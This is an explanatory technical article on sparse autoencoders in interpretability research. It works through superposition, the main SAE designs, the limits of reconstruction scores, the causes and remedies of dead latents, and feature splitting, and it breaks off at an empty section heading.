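# Feature splitting, feature absorption, dead latents and seed dependence in sparse autoencoders

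## What a sparse autoencoder learns and how it is usually scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to rebuild the internal activations of a larger network from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. They hope that each entry will stand for one concept, so that a person can read an activation vector as a short list of concepts. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. In an early application of the method, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) wrote that a complete list of a model's features could support a guarantee that the model will not do dangerous things such as deceive, which they called an ambitious dream. That goal depends on the dictionary holding the right entries, which the scores researchers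 normally use to compare SAEs do not measure.

### Features as directions

A layer of a neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, one per neuron, called the activation vector. For a layer of d neurons, this vector is a point in d-dimensional space. A language model produces one such vector at every layer for every token (a word or a piece of a word).

Interpreting the vector one neuron at a time often fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Knowing that this neuron is active therefore tells a researcher very little about the text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

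The usual explanation combines two hypotheses. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a feature as a direction in activation space, which may involve many neurons, and the activation vector is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. The superposition hypothesis adds that the network stores more features than the space has dimensions. Only d directions can be exactly perpendicular in d dimensions, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. Storing features this way causes interference, since an active feature looks like a slight activation of every feature whose direction overlaps with its own. When features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, two overlapping features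 seldom occur together, so interference does little harm.

Elhage and colleagues showed this with a tiny network that had only two dimensions to represent five features of unequal importance. When the features were dense, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

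*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example that is easy to calculate with. Suppose a network has two dimensions in which to represent colour. It can give red the direction (1, 0), green (−0.5, 0.87) and blue (−0.5, −0.87), three arrows spread evenly around a circle. Some colours then land on the same point. For example, a dark red with one third of full red and no green or blue has the same vector as a salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. If at most two of the three primaries may be present, every point corresponds to one colour. Sparsity therefore makes it possible to recover the features from the vector, and an SAE relies on it.

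Neither hypothesis is established. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists representations that single directions do not describe well, and notes that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Bricken and colleagues illustrate the second point with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The lowest attainable prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron responds to only one feature and about 0.7 if it responds to two, so training can favour a polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

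### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two halves. Writing x for the activation vector, the encoder computes a list f of latent activations and the decoder turns that list into a reconstruction x̂:

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are bias vectors, and σ is a nonlinear function that sets most entries of f to zero. Each latent has an encoder direction, which is a row of E, and a decoder direction, which is a column of D. The encoder direction and the bias determine when the latent activates. The latent then adds its decoder direction to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation. The number of latents, called the SAE's width, is usually much larger than the number of dimensions of x. Bricken and colleagues tried widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons.

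In the original design σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … )

over a very large sample of activation vectors (8 billion, for Bricken and colleagues). The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the latent activations, and the constant λ sets how heavily they count. No label or concept enters the formula anywhere. Whatever meaning the latents have must come as a by-product of reconstructing well with few of them.

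One forward pass in the colour plane can be worked through by hand. Suppose an SAE has three latents whose encoder and decoder directions are both the red, green and blue arrows. Each encoder bias is −0.1, the decoder bias is zero, and the input is x = (0.9, 0.2), a slightly impure red. Multiplying x by each encoder direction gives 0.9, −0.28 and −0.62. Adding the bias gives the pre-activations 0.8, −0.38 and −0.72, and the ReLU leaves 0.8, 0 and 0, so only the red latent is active. The decoder multiplies the red arrow by 0.8 and returns (0.8, 0). The squared error is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, and with λ = 0.1 the penalty adds 0.08, for a loss of 0.13.

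The activations are less accurate for a mixture. Full red plus 0.8 of green is the vector (0.6, 0.69), and the same steps produce activations of 0.5 for red and 0.2 for green. The right latents are active, but far too weakly. Because the two arrows point partly against each other, green lowers the red activation by 0.4 and red lowers the green activation by 0.5, an effect called interference. The bias lowers each by another 0.1.

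### Four ways of enforcing sparsity

Ideally, the penalty would be on the number of active latents, but that number does not change when an activation changes slightly, so gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which networks learn, has no slope to follow. The L1 penalty provides a slope, but *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes two drawbacks. The penalty depends on the size of the activations as well as their number, so training pushes even correct activations towards zero. An SAE could also reduce the penalty without activating fewer latents, by scaling its encoder down and its decoder up, so designers normally hold every decoder direction at length one.

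Newer designs separate the choice of active latents from their strength. The TopK SAE, from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), drops the sparsity penalty. It keeps the k largest pre-activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. This lets the researcher choose the sparsity directly, but every input gets the same number of active latents, however complicated it is. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes this by keeping the n × k largest pre-activations across a batch of n inputs. In the paper's tests, some inputs had a single active latent and others had more than 80. After training, the method replaces the ranking with a fixed threshold so that an input's code doesn't depend on the rest of its batch. The threshold is the smallest activation kept in each batch, averaged over batches.

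The JumpReLU SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues learns a separate threshold for each latent. Pre-activations below the threshold become zero, and those above it pass through unchanged. The loss adds a penalty of λ for each active latent. Because a step function has no useful gradient, the training procedure estimates one from the pre-activations near the threshold. The threshold rises if these borderline activations improve the reconstruction by less than λ and falls if they improve it by more.

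The table shows the results of applying the four rules to three inputs in the colour plane: the impure red, the mixture, and a very faint red at (0.15, 0), whose only positive pre-activation is 0.05. Here k = 1, the JumpReLU threshold is 0.3, and the rest of the SAE is unchanged. The last column gives L0, the average number of latents active per input.

| Rule | Impure red | Red and green mixture | Faint red | L0 |
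|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | red 0.8 | red 0.5, green 0.2 | red 0.05 | 1.33 |
| TopK | red 0.8 | red 0.5 | red 0.05 | 1 |
| BatchTopK | red 0.8 | red 0.5, green 0.2 | none | 1 |
| JumpReLU | red 0.8 | red 0.5 | none | 0.67 |

### Reconstruction scores

Researchers usually compare SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given L0. Squared error depends on the scale of the activations, so Gao and colleagues divide it by the error from always predicting the mean activation vector. One minus that ratio is the explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than predicting the mean.

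Small errors in the vector may still matter a great deal to the network, so a further score measures the effect on the network's own task. For a language model that task is to predict the next token, and its loss is lower the more probability it gives to the token that really comes next. The researcher runs the model three times: untouched, with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activation, and with zeros in its place. Then, in the form that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, use,

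loss recovered = (loss with SAE − loss with zeros) / (original loss − loss with zeros)

If the three losses were 3.0, 3.3 and 12.0, the SAE would recover (3.3 − 12.0) / (3.0 − 12.0), or about 97%.

Such scores overstate how good a reconstruction is. Zeroing the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output, damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues' SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this measure, yet GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

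SAEs can also rank differently depending on the score. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK had a lower squared error than JumpReLU at every sparsity they tried, but did less damage to the model's predictions only at the sparsest setting.

### Probes, and what reconstruction leaves out

Checking whether a latent matches a concept requires an independent way to identify the concept. The basic tool for comparing directions is cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Any two of the colour arrows have a cosine similarity of −0.5.

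A linear probe provides a direction for comparison. It is a classifier trained on labelled activation vectors, say from favourable and unfavourable reviews, that computes a weighted sum of each vector's entries and predicts yes if the sum passes a threshold. The weights form a direction in activation space that tracks the concept. A k-sparse probe is the same classifier restricted to k latents of an SAE (or k neurons). Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, choose the k latents by first fitting a probe to all of them under an L1 penalty and keeping those with the largest weights. Karvonen and colleagues keep the latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples. With k = 1, the probe's accuracy measures how well a single latent identifies the concept. If accuracy is poor at k = 1 and good at k = 5, the information is present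 but spread across several latents. The method covers only concepts that someone has labelled, and Gao and colleagues, who ran a one-latent version on 61 classification tasks, caution that it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

Reconstruction scores need no such assumptions, but they don't measure whether latents correspond to concepts. Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both illustrate this with an SAE of unlimited width that activates one latent per input. It could act as a lookup table, with a separate latent for every possible activation vector, and reconstruct each vector perfectly at an L0 of 1, the best possible result for both reconstruction and sparsity. But two sentences about the same city would activate two unrelated latents, and no latent would represent the city.

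In the colour plane, 360 latents come close to this if their arrows are one degree apart and only one latent is active at a time. Some arrow always lies within half a degree of the input, so the reconstruction error is less than 0.01% of the vector's squared length. The dictionary of red, green and blue contains the true features by construction, but its error on the mixture of red and green is 25%, even with the bias removed and both correct latents active. A better encoder could close that gap, but it would still need two active latents where the 360-latent dictionary needs one. Selecting by reconstruction and L0 would therefore favour the 360-latent dictionary over the one that contains the true features.

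Real SAEs are far from this limit, because the number of arrows needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimensions, but a milder form of the problem arises at ordinary widths. Gao and colleagues observe that a larger dictionary loosens the bottleneck and makes a low error easier to reach, so comparing errors across widths is not a fair way to compare the latents. Karvonen and colleagues call the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE. This seems right, because a dictionary that reconstructs badly has missed something, but one that reconstructs well may have divided the activations in any number of ways. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would show whether their SAE was working and reported that they had not yet found a satisfactory one.

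Tests of individual latents have since exposed four faults. A dead latent never activates during a long evaluation window, often 10 million tokens. In feature splitting, several more specific latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent from a smaller dictionary. In feature absorption, a general latent fails to activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific latent represents its direction on those inputs. Seed dependence means that changing only the random seed used in training changes the learned latents.

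## Dead latents: why some dictionary entries never activate

A dead latent never activates, so it adds nothing to any reconstruction, and an SAE with half its latents dead effectively has half its stated width. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead in SAEs trained on OpenAI's GPT-2 small without countermeasures. They also cite an SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained at Anthropic in 2024, in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive.

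### Dead latents and rare latents

No finite sample can prove that a latent never activates, so whether a latent counts as dead depends on the window, meaning the amount of data checked. Gao and colleagues use the common window of 10 million tokens. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) uses 100,000 held-out examples. If a latent activates on a fraction p of tokens, and tokens are independent, the chance that it stays inactive for N tokens is about e^(−pN). A latent that activates once per million tokens would look dead in 90% of windows of 100,000 tokens, but in fewer than one in 20,000 windows of 10 million. Real tokens are not independent. A rare topic tends to fill one document and be absent from thousands of others, so the true chance of missing a rare latent is higher.

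The right window also depends on the width. With k active latents out of n, the average latent activates on k/n of the tokens. Simon and colleagues mostly use k = 64 and n = 8,192, so the average latent activates once every 128 tokens and 100,000 examples are plenty. They found the dead count levels off at about 100,000 examples. In an SAE with 16 million latents and 32 active per token, the average latent would activate once every 500,000 tokens. About 82% of the latents would not activate in a window of 100,000 tokens, even if all of them were alive and equally active.

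The distinction matters because a rare latent can be a good one. A latent for an obscure chemical, for example, should be inactive on almost all inputs. Training also adjusts a rare latent each time it activates, whereas a dead latent gets no adjustments.

### Why a dead latent gets no gradient

When a latent is inactive on an input, a small change to its encoder direction leaves its activation at zero, so the loss stays the same and the gradient is zero. The gradient for its decoder direction is also zero, because the reconstruction multiplies that direction by the activation. If the latent is inactive on every input, training changes neither direction. It can become active again only if something else changes, such as a bias that all latents share or the activations of other latents.

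Simon and colleagues distinguish two ways a latent can be dead. In death by ReLU, its pre-activation is negative on every input, so the ReLU always returns zero. In death by TopK, its pre-activation is positive on some inputs but never ranks among the k largest. A latent in a JumpReLU SAE is similarly dead if its pre-activation never exceeds its learned threshold.

### How an offset in the activations makes latents dead from the start

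The share of latents that are dead can vary widely between networks, even with the same SAE design. With identical settings, Simon and colleagues found a share near zero on GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. Within ESM3, a language model for proteins, the share ranged from 20% to 80% across layers. They attribute this variation to dimensions of the activation vector that have a large, nearly constant value on every input, so that the activations vary around a point far from zero.

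To see how an offset affects a latent, write μ for the mean activation vector and e for the latent's encoder direction. At the start of training the biases are zero in their setup, and the pre-activation splits into two parts:

e·x = e·μ + e·(x − μ)

The first part, the shift, is the same for every input. The second, the signal, depends on the input. If the shift is much larger than the signal, the input hardly affects whether the latent activates.

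The colour plane shows both kinds of death. Suppose the network adds the constant vector (10, 0) to every activation. The colour contributes between −1 and 1 to each latent's pre-activation, while the constant adds 10 for the red latent and subtracts 5 for green and blue. If we ignore the small encoder bias, the green and blue latents have pre-activations between −6 and −4 and are dead by ReLU. The red latent's pre-activation is between 9 and 11, so it activates on every colour, including pure blue. A fourth latent for yellow, with the direction (0.5, 0.87), would have a pre-activation between 4 and 6. It would pass the ReLU, but TopK with k = 1 keeps only the largest pre-activation, which is always the red latent's, so the yellow latent would be dead by TopK.

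Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the offset by a ratio. If s is the list of standard deviations, one for each dimension of the activation vector, then

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖s‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. A γ of 5 means that the mean is five times as long as the typical deviation from it.

### The two death rates

The starting share of dead latents follows from γ. Encoder directions start as random unit vectors. When the dimension d is large, the inner product of a random unit vector with a fixed vector v is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation ‖v‖/√d. The shifts therefore have a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d across latents, and the signal of a typical latent has a standard deviation of ‖s‖/√d.

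An evaluation on N inputs gives the signal N chances to lift a latent above zero. Among 100,000 draws from a normal distribution, about one exceeds 4.26 standard deviations. A latent is therefore dead by ReLU if its shift is negative and larger than 4.26 standard deviations of the signal. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shifts turns this cutoff into −4.26/γ, and the number of dimensions cancels out. With Φ(z) as the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z,

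P(dead by ReLU) = Φ(−C/γ), where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N)

For death by TopK the cutoff is higher than zero. When the shifts are much larger than the signals, nearly the same k latents have the largest pre-activations on every input. Another latent has to reach the level of shift that only k of the n latents exceed, which lies t standard deviations above the average shift. The same argument with this higher bar gives

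P(dead by TopK) ≈ Φ(t − C/γ), where t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n)

For k = 64 and n = 8,192, t is 2.42. The table shows the results of both formulas for 100,000 inputs. The TopK rate includes the latents that are dead under ReLU, because a latent that never exceeds zero never reaches t either.

| | γ = 5 | γ = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| C/γ | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Never above zero, Φ(−C/γ) | 19.7% | 38.8% |
| Never among the 64 largest, Φ(2.42 − C/γ) | 94.2% | 98.4% |
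| Latents alive, out of 8,192 | about 480 | about 130 |

As γ grows further, the dead-latent rate for ReLU approaches 50%, because half of all random directions point away from the mean. The rate for TopK approaches 1 − k/n, or 99.2%, where the same 64 latents activate on every input. Shortening the window from 100,000 inputs to 10,000 has only a modest effect, raising the ReLU rate at γ = 5 from 19.7% to 22.8%.

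### Testing the formulas

Simon and colleagues first tested the formulas on artificial activations, for which they could set γ. Each sample combined five of 100 known features in 50 dimensions, plus a constant in one dimension. The share of dead latents rose with γ throughout. They got the same curves when they held the mean fixed and changed the spread, which indicates that the ratio matters rather than either one alone. The TopK formula, which assumes a large offset, became accurate above a γ of about 3.

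They then measured γ and the starting dead share for 454 model-layer combinations across 19 models of text, images, proteins and DNA. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two quantities rank the cases in the same order, was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK, with no parameters fitted to the data. AlphaFold3 has a γ of about 15. The TopK formula predicts a starting dead share of 98.4% for that value, and the measured share was about 98%. GPT-2's γ is below 1.

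This strongly supports γ as a predictor of how many latents start dead, with some limits. Layers of one model resemble each other, so the 454 combinations amount to far fewer independent tests. The text models in the set are also small by current standards. The result also depends on how one measures γ. Simon and colleagues first rescale every token's activation vector to a common length, because a few very long vectors inflate the spread and hide the offset. Without this step, the correlation within one large image model, DINOv3-7B, was −0.61.

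The formula for death by ReLU also predicts too many dead latents when the signal has heavy tails, meaning more extreme values than a normal distribution. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest signal in 100,000 inputs was typically 8 standard deviations, so some latents with strongly negative shifts still activated occasionally.

### Why some dead latents recover and others do not

An SAE can in principle learn to remove the offset. Many designs, including those of Gao and colleagues and of Simon and colleagues, subtract the decoder bias c from the input before encoding it, so the encoder receives x − c. If c reaches μ, every shift disappears. Simon and colleagues tracked this on artificial data and found that latents recover from the two kinds of death at very different speeds.

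At γ = 20, most latents that were dead by TopK revived within about 200,000 training steps, whether or not the bias could change. The latents aligned with the mean first learned to reconstruct it with large activations, which later shrank. This lowered the activation needed to enter the top k, so other latents could enter. Latents that were dead by ReLU recovered only as the bias changed, and they stayed dead for the whole run when it was frozen.

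The bias moves slowly because the live latents learn to reconstruct the mean long before it does, which leaves little error to push the bias towards μ. The latents learn faster because their encoder weights multiply the input, so a small change in a weight has a large effect when the input is large, while a change in the bias has the same effect whatever the input's size. At γ of 5 or less, the bias covered about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps. At γ of 30 or more, it had covered only 50–70% after 2 million steps, and 75–90% of the latents were still dead.

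The fast recovery also causes new deaths. As the activations of the mean-aligned latents shrink, some fall below zero, and those latents become dead by ReLU. At γ = 20 these new deaths offset about half of the TopK revivals, and at γ = 30 nearly all of them. The total number of dead latents can therefore look constant while many latents revive and others die.

So γ predicts how many latents start dead, but not how long recovery takes, which depends on the absolute size of the mean. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15 and both start with about 98% dead. The mean is about 80,000 long in AlphaFold3 and about 500 in the ESM3 layer. After equal training the share in ESM3 had fallen to 83%, while in AlphaFold3 it was still 98%. (The 72% in the comparison with GPT-2 evidently comes from other runs.)

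### Resampling, ghost gradients and AuxK

Researchers tried to revive dead latents well before this account of their origin appeared. *Towards Monosemanticity* used resampling, which pauses training at intervals, identifies the latents that have not activated for some time, and gives them new weights that point towards inputs the SAE reconstructs badly. Gao and colleagues resampled four times per run when training older designs for comparison.

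Ghost gradients, which Jermyn and Templeton at Anthropic described in January 2024, replaced these occasional restarts with a continuous training signal. The dead latents produce their own reconstruction, using an exponential instead of the ReLU, so even a negative pre-activation gives a small positive output. Gradients can then flow back through that reconstruction to the dead latents' weights. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) still used this method to train its ReLU SAEs. Simon and colleagues found that ghost gradients helped somewhat with latents that died during training but did not fix deaths from an offset. They suspect the exponential is the cause. At a pre-activation of −10, it is about 0.00005, which leaves almost no gradient.

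AuxK, the auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues, works in a similar way for TopK SAEs:

1. Flag a latent as dead if it has not activated for a set number of tokens, typically 10 million.
2. Compute the error that the live latents leave, e = x − x̂.
3. Select the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and use them alone to reconstruct that error. If z holds their activations, the result is ê = Dz.
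4. Train on the sum of both errors, with a small weight α on the second, typically 1/32:

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

AuxK gives the dead latents a gradient towards whatever the live ones have missed, and adds about 10% to the computation. Gao and colleagues combined it with tied initialisation, which starts each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction. Each latent then activates at first on inputs that its decoder direction can help to reconstruct. With both methods, only 7% of the 16 million latents in their largest SAE were dead.

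AuxK cannot help a latent that is dead by ReLU. It applies a ReLU to the dead latents before computing ê, so a latent with a negative pre-activation contributes zero and gets no gradient from the auxiliary loss either. A latent that is dead by TopK has a positive pre-activation on some inputs, so it can contribute to ê and receive a gradient on those inputs.

In Simon and colleagues' experiment at γ = 20, AuxK reduced the number of latents dead by ReLU, because its extra gradient kept many latents from falling below zero when the activations shrank. They write in their introduction that AuxK speeds up recovery from death by TopK, but in this experiment latents dead by TopK revived at about the same pace with and without it. AuxK also did not revive latents already dead by ReLU or make the bias learn faster. This explains why it works well at moderate γ, where many latents die by ReLU during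 training, and poorly at γ of 30 or more, where most of those deaths are present from the start.

### Mean-centering

If the offset causes the deaths, removing it before training should prevent them. Simon and colleagues did this by starting the decoder bias at the centre of the activations instead of at zero, which removes the shift for every latent. In ESM3 this cut the share of latents that were dead at the start of training from 83% to nearly zero, and in AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%. After training on layer 24 of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead with the standard method, about 25% with AuxK, and nearly none with this mean-centering. Together with the experiments on artificial data, these results are good evidence that the offset is a cause of the deaths.

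In four of the 19 models, a few tokens with extremely large activations pull the ordinary mean far from the typical token, so the choice of centre matters. Centring layer 20 of ModernBERT-Large, a text model, on the ordinary mean raised the starting dead share from 35% to 88%. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, is less sensitive to extreme tokens, and centring on it reduced the share to zero.

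The extra live latents also carried useful information. For ESM3, Simon and colleagues tested SAEs on 187 known biological concepts, counting a concept as captured if at least one latent identified it with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) above 0.7. A standard SAE with 8,192 latents captured 73 concepts, while mean-centered SAEs captured 100 with 2,048 latents and 127 with 8,192.

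Bricken and colleagues and Gao and colleagues had already used a form of mean-centering by starting the decoder bias at the geometric median, although later Anthropic recipes dropped this step. The 90% dead latents that Gao and colleagues reported are hard to explain by the offset alone, because the experiment used GPT-2 small, which has little offset, and their standard recipe included centering. The failing runs lacked AuxK and tied initialisation. The SAE also had 2 million latents, roughly 250 times as many as Simon and colleagues typically used. Very wide dictionaries evidently lose latents for reasons that γ does not capture.

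A low dead count can be misleading by itself, because an SAE can avoid dead latents by ceasing to be sparse. With mean-centering, Simon and colleagues' JumpReLU SAEs had no dead latents on AlphaFold3, but they activated more than 640 latents per input instead of the intended 64.

### Low-rank activations and whitening

Latents can also fail to rank in the top k when the activations vary mainly along a few directions. Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, is an extreme case. Its activations have 4,096 dimensions, but four principal components (perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the data vary along them) account for 99% of the variance. Latents aligned with those four have large pre-activations on many inputs, and the rest rarely outrank them. For Evo1, mean-centering reduced the share of latents that were dead at the start of training only from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead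 after training.

Whitening removes this imbalance by rotating the activations so that each axis is a principal component, then rescaling every axis to the same variance. After whitening, Simon and colleagues found no dead latents at the start of training in any of their models. However, whitening also changes the SAE's objective. An error along a direction that originally had a thousandth of the variance now counts as much as an error along the largest one, and some of those small directions may be noise. For this reason, Simon and colleagues recommend mean-centering for most models and whitening only where a few components dominate.

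Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, found a milder version of the problem in ordinary language models. They measured the effective rank of attention outputs, the vectors that an attention layer adds to the residual stream. Effective rank equals the full dimension when the activations vary equally in every direction and falls as the variation concentrates in fewer directions. It was about 60% of the full dimension for attention outputs and about 90% for the residual stream. In a published set of SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the layers with the lowest effective rank had the most dead latents.

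Their remedy, Active Subspace Initialization, changes how the latents are initialized and leaves the activations unchanged. It projects the initial decoder directions onto the top principal components, typically 768 of 4,096, and copies the projected directions to the encoder. The results below are averages over three seeds for a middle layer of Llama, with 32,768 latents, 50 of them active per token.

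| Method | Dead latents | Normalised squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 16,144 | 0.334 |
| AuxK | 55 | 0.322 |
| Active Subspace Initialization | 4 | 0.317 |

AuxK's strong result here would be expected if most of these latents were dead because TopK never selected them, since a latent with positive pre-activations can learn from the auxiliary loss. Starting the latents in a random subspace instead made everything worse, so the choice of directions matters. In Evo1, where one or two directions dominate, the method had little effect at ordinary settings.

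Low rank is only part of the explanation. The residual streams at layers 15 and 23 of Llama have almost the same effective rank (3,611 and 3,634 out of 4,096). Yet with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 32, Wang and colleagues found 46% of latents dead at layer 15 and 0.3% at layer 23. They describe the causal mechanism as unresolved. The two papers' effective ranks are also on different scales. Wang and colleagues compute theirs from the standard deviations along each direction, while Simon and colleagues use the variances, which makes any imbalance look larger. For two directions with standard deviations of 10 and 1, the first method gives 1.36 and the second gives 1.06. Simon and colleagues' rule of thumb, that whitening is needed when the effective rank is below about 2% of the full dimension, applies only to their version.

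Other latents die during training, and neither centering nor whitening prevents this. A mean-centered ReLU SAE on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 started with no dead latents, but a strong L1 penalty left about 80% dead. High learning rates can have the same effect, and so can Adam, the usual optimiser. Adam bases each update on running averages of past gradients, which go out of date while a latent is inactive. When the latent activates again, the update may be far too large and may deactivate it again. A variant, SparseAdam, changes the averages and weights only for latents that receive a gradient. Wang and colleagues needed it at the largest scale, an SAE with a million latents, where combining it with their initialisation cut the dead share from 87% to below 1%.

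### What dead latents cost

Dead latents waste memory and computation, but the bigger problem for anyone studying the dictionary is that its stated width overstates how many latents ever activate. The next table uses the shares of dead latents that Wang and colleagues measured in Llama to estimate the number of live ones.

| Activations | Width 16,384 | Width 32,768 | Width 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
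| Attention output, layer 15, L0 of 32 | 5,100 | 6,600 | 8,400 |
| Attention output, layer 15, L0 of 128 | 13,900 | 24,400 | 41,200 |
| Residual stream, layer 23, L0 of 32 | 16,400 | 32,700 | 64,700 |

In each row the stated width grows fourfold. The number of live latents also grows almost fourfold in the residual stream, but only 1.6-fold in the attention output at the same L0. A researcher who found few new concepts in the widest attention dictionary might conclude that the layer contained no more, when the small increase in live latents could also explain the result. Comparisons across L0 have the same problem, since at a width of 65,536 the attention SAE with an L0 of 128 has about five times as many live latents as the one with an L0 of 32.

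Counting only live latents partly corrects this distortion, but some live latents are more useful than others. At the largest widths, AuxK left fewer dead latents than Active Subspace Initialization alone but reconstructed worse. Wang and colleagues conclude that the latents AuxK revived contributed little to the reconstruction. Comparing dictionaries of different widths therefore requires both the number of live latents and some measure of what the additional ones represent.

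## Feature splitting: what changes when the dictionary grows

Widening a dictionary adds live latents, but many of them cover concepts that a narrower dictionary already covered. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. Their SAE with 512 latents had a single latent for base64, a format that writes arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Their SAE with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one responded mostly to letters in base64 strings, another mostly to digits, and the last to strings that encode ordinary text.

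Latents from one split have similar decoder directions, so they cluster together in a plot of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the network itself has such clusters of closely related features, and that a narrow dictionary summarises each cluster with one latent. If so, a wider dictionary describes the same clusters in more detail. But the SAE's loss can also reward a split for reasons that have little to do with how the network works, so a new latent doesn't necessarily reveal anything new about the network.

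### Two ways a split can lower the loss

A split can make the reconstruction more accurate. Suppose a network represents letters in base64 by the vector (1, 0.3) and digits by (1, −0.3). A single latent with the direction (1, 0) reconstructs both as (1, 0), with a squared error of 0.09. Two latents, one for each vector, remove the error. Each input activates only one of them, so L0 stays at 1. The new decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.83 with each other and 0.96 with the old one, which explains why the directions of split latents form clusters.

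A split can also make the code sparser without making it more accurate. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents, one for each colour and each shape, needs two active latents for a blue square, while a dictionary of nine, one for each combination, needs only one. If the blue and square directions are perpendicular and both features have strength one, the L1 penalty falls from 2λ to about 1.41λ, because a single latent pointing halfway between them needs an activation of √2. Both dictionaries reconstruct the input perfectly, so the nine-latent dictionary has the lower loss, even though it has no latent for blue.

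In an extreme case, extra latents lower the loss without any useful training. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a toy distribution on which a random dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower loss (error plus sparsity penalty) than the best possible dictionary of two latents. The 360 arrows in the colour plane work in much the same way.

### Counting splits with a probe

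Chanin and colleagues found a clear split in Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind published for its Gemma 2 models. One of these SAEs, trained on layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105. Its latent 7112 activates on tokens that start with a lowercase "l", and its latent 7657 on tokens that start with an uppercase "L".

To detect such splits automatically, Chanin and colleagues train k-sparse probes to recognise tokens that start with a given letter, and increase k one latent at a time. If an added latent raises the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03, they count it as part of a split. For "L", the score jumped between k = 1 and k = 2, but for "N" in the same SAE it stayed roughly constant. They chose the 0.03 threshold after looking at cases like "L", where the jump was between 0.05 and 0.1.

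This test finds splits into a few large pieces but can miss splits into many small ones. Suppose two latents never activate on a wrong token and together cover every token that starts with the letter. If the second covers a share s of those tokens, adding it raises F1 by s/(2 − s). A rise of 0.03 then corresponds to a share of about 6%, and rises of 0.05 to 0.1 correspond to shares of about 10% to 18%. The test would miss a concept divided evenly among 64 or more latents, because adding any one of them would raise F1 by less than 0.03.

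The test also examines only one SAE at a time. It shows that several latents share a concept, but showing that a single latent covers the whole concept in a narrower SAE requires comparing the two SAEs.

Across the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, Chanin and colleagues found more splits per letter at lower L0. An experiment in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) seems at first to conflict with this. Its networks had 64 hidden neurons and a task that limits the number of meaningful features, and its SAEs had between half and 16 times as many latents as the networks had hidden neurons. With an L1 weight of 0.1 or more, the number of features found levelled off as the SAE grew. With a weight of 0.01 it kept growing, which the paper attributes to splitting, and with a weight of 10 the penalty suppressed the features altogether.

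The two results need not conflict, because Chanin and colleagues counted the latents that share one labelled concept, while the other experiment measured the number of features across the whole dictionary as its width increased. A strong penalty can favour more specific latents and still limit the total number of latents the SAE uses. Neither result supports a general rule about whether a sparser SAE splits features more or less.

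### When a split does harm

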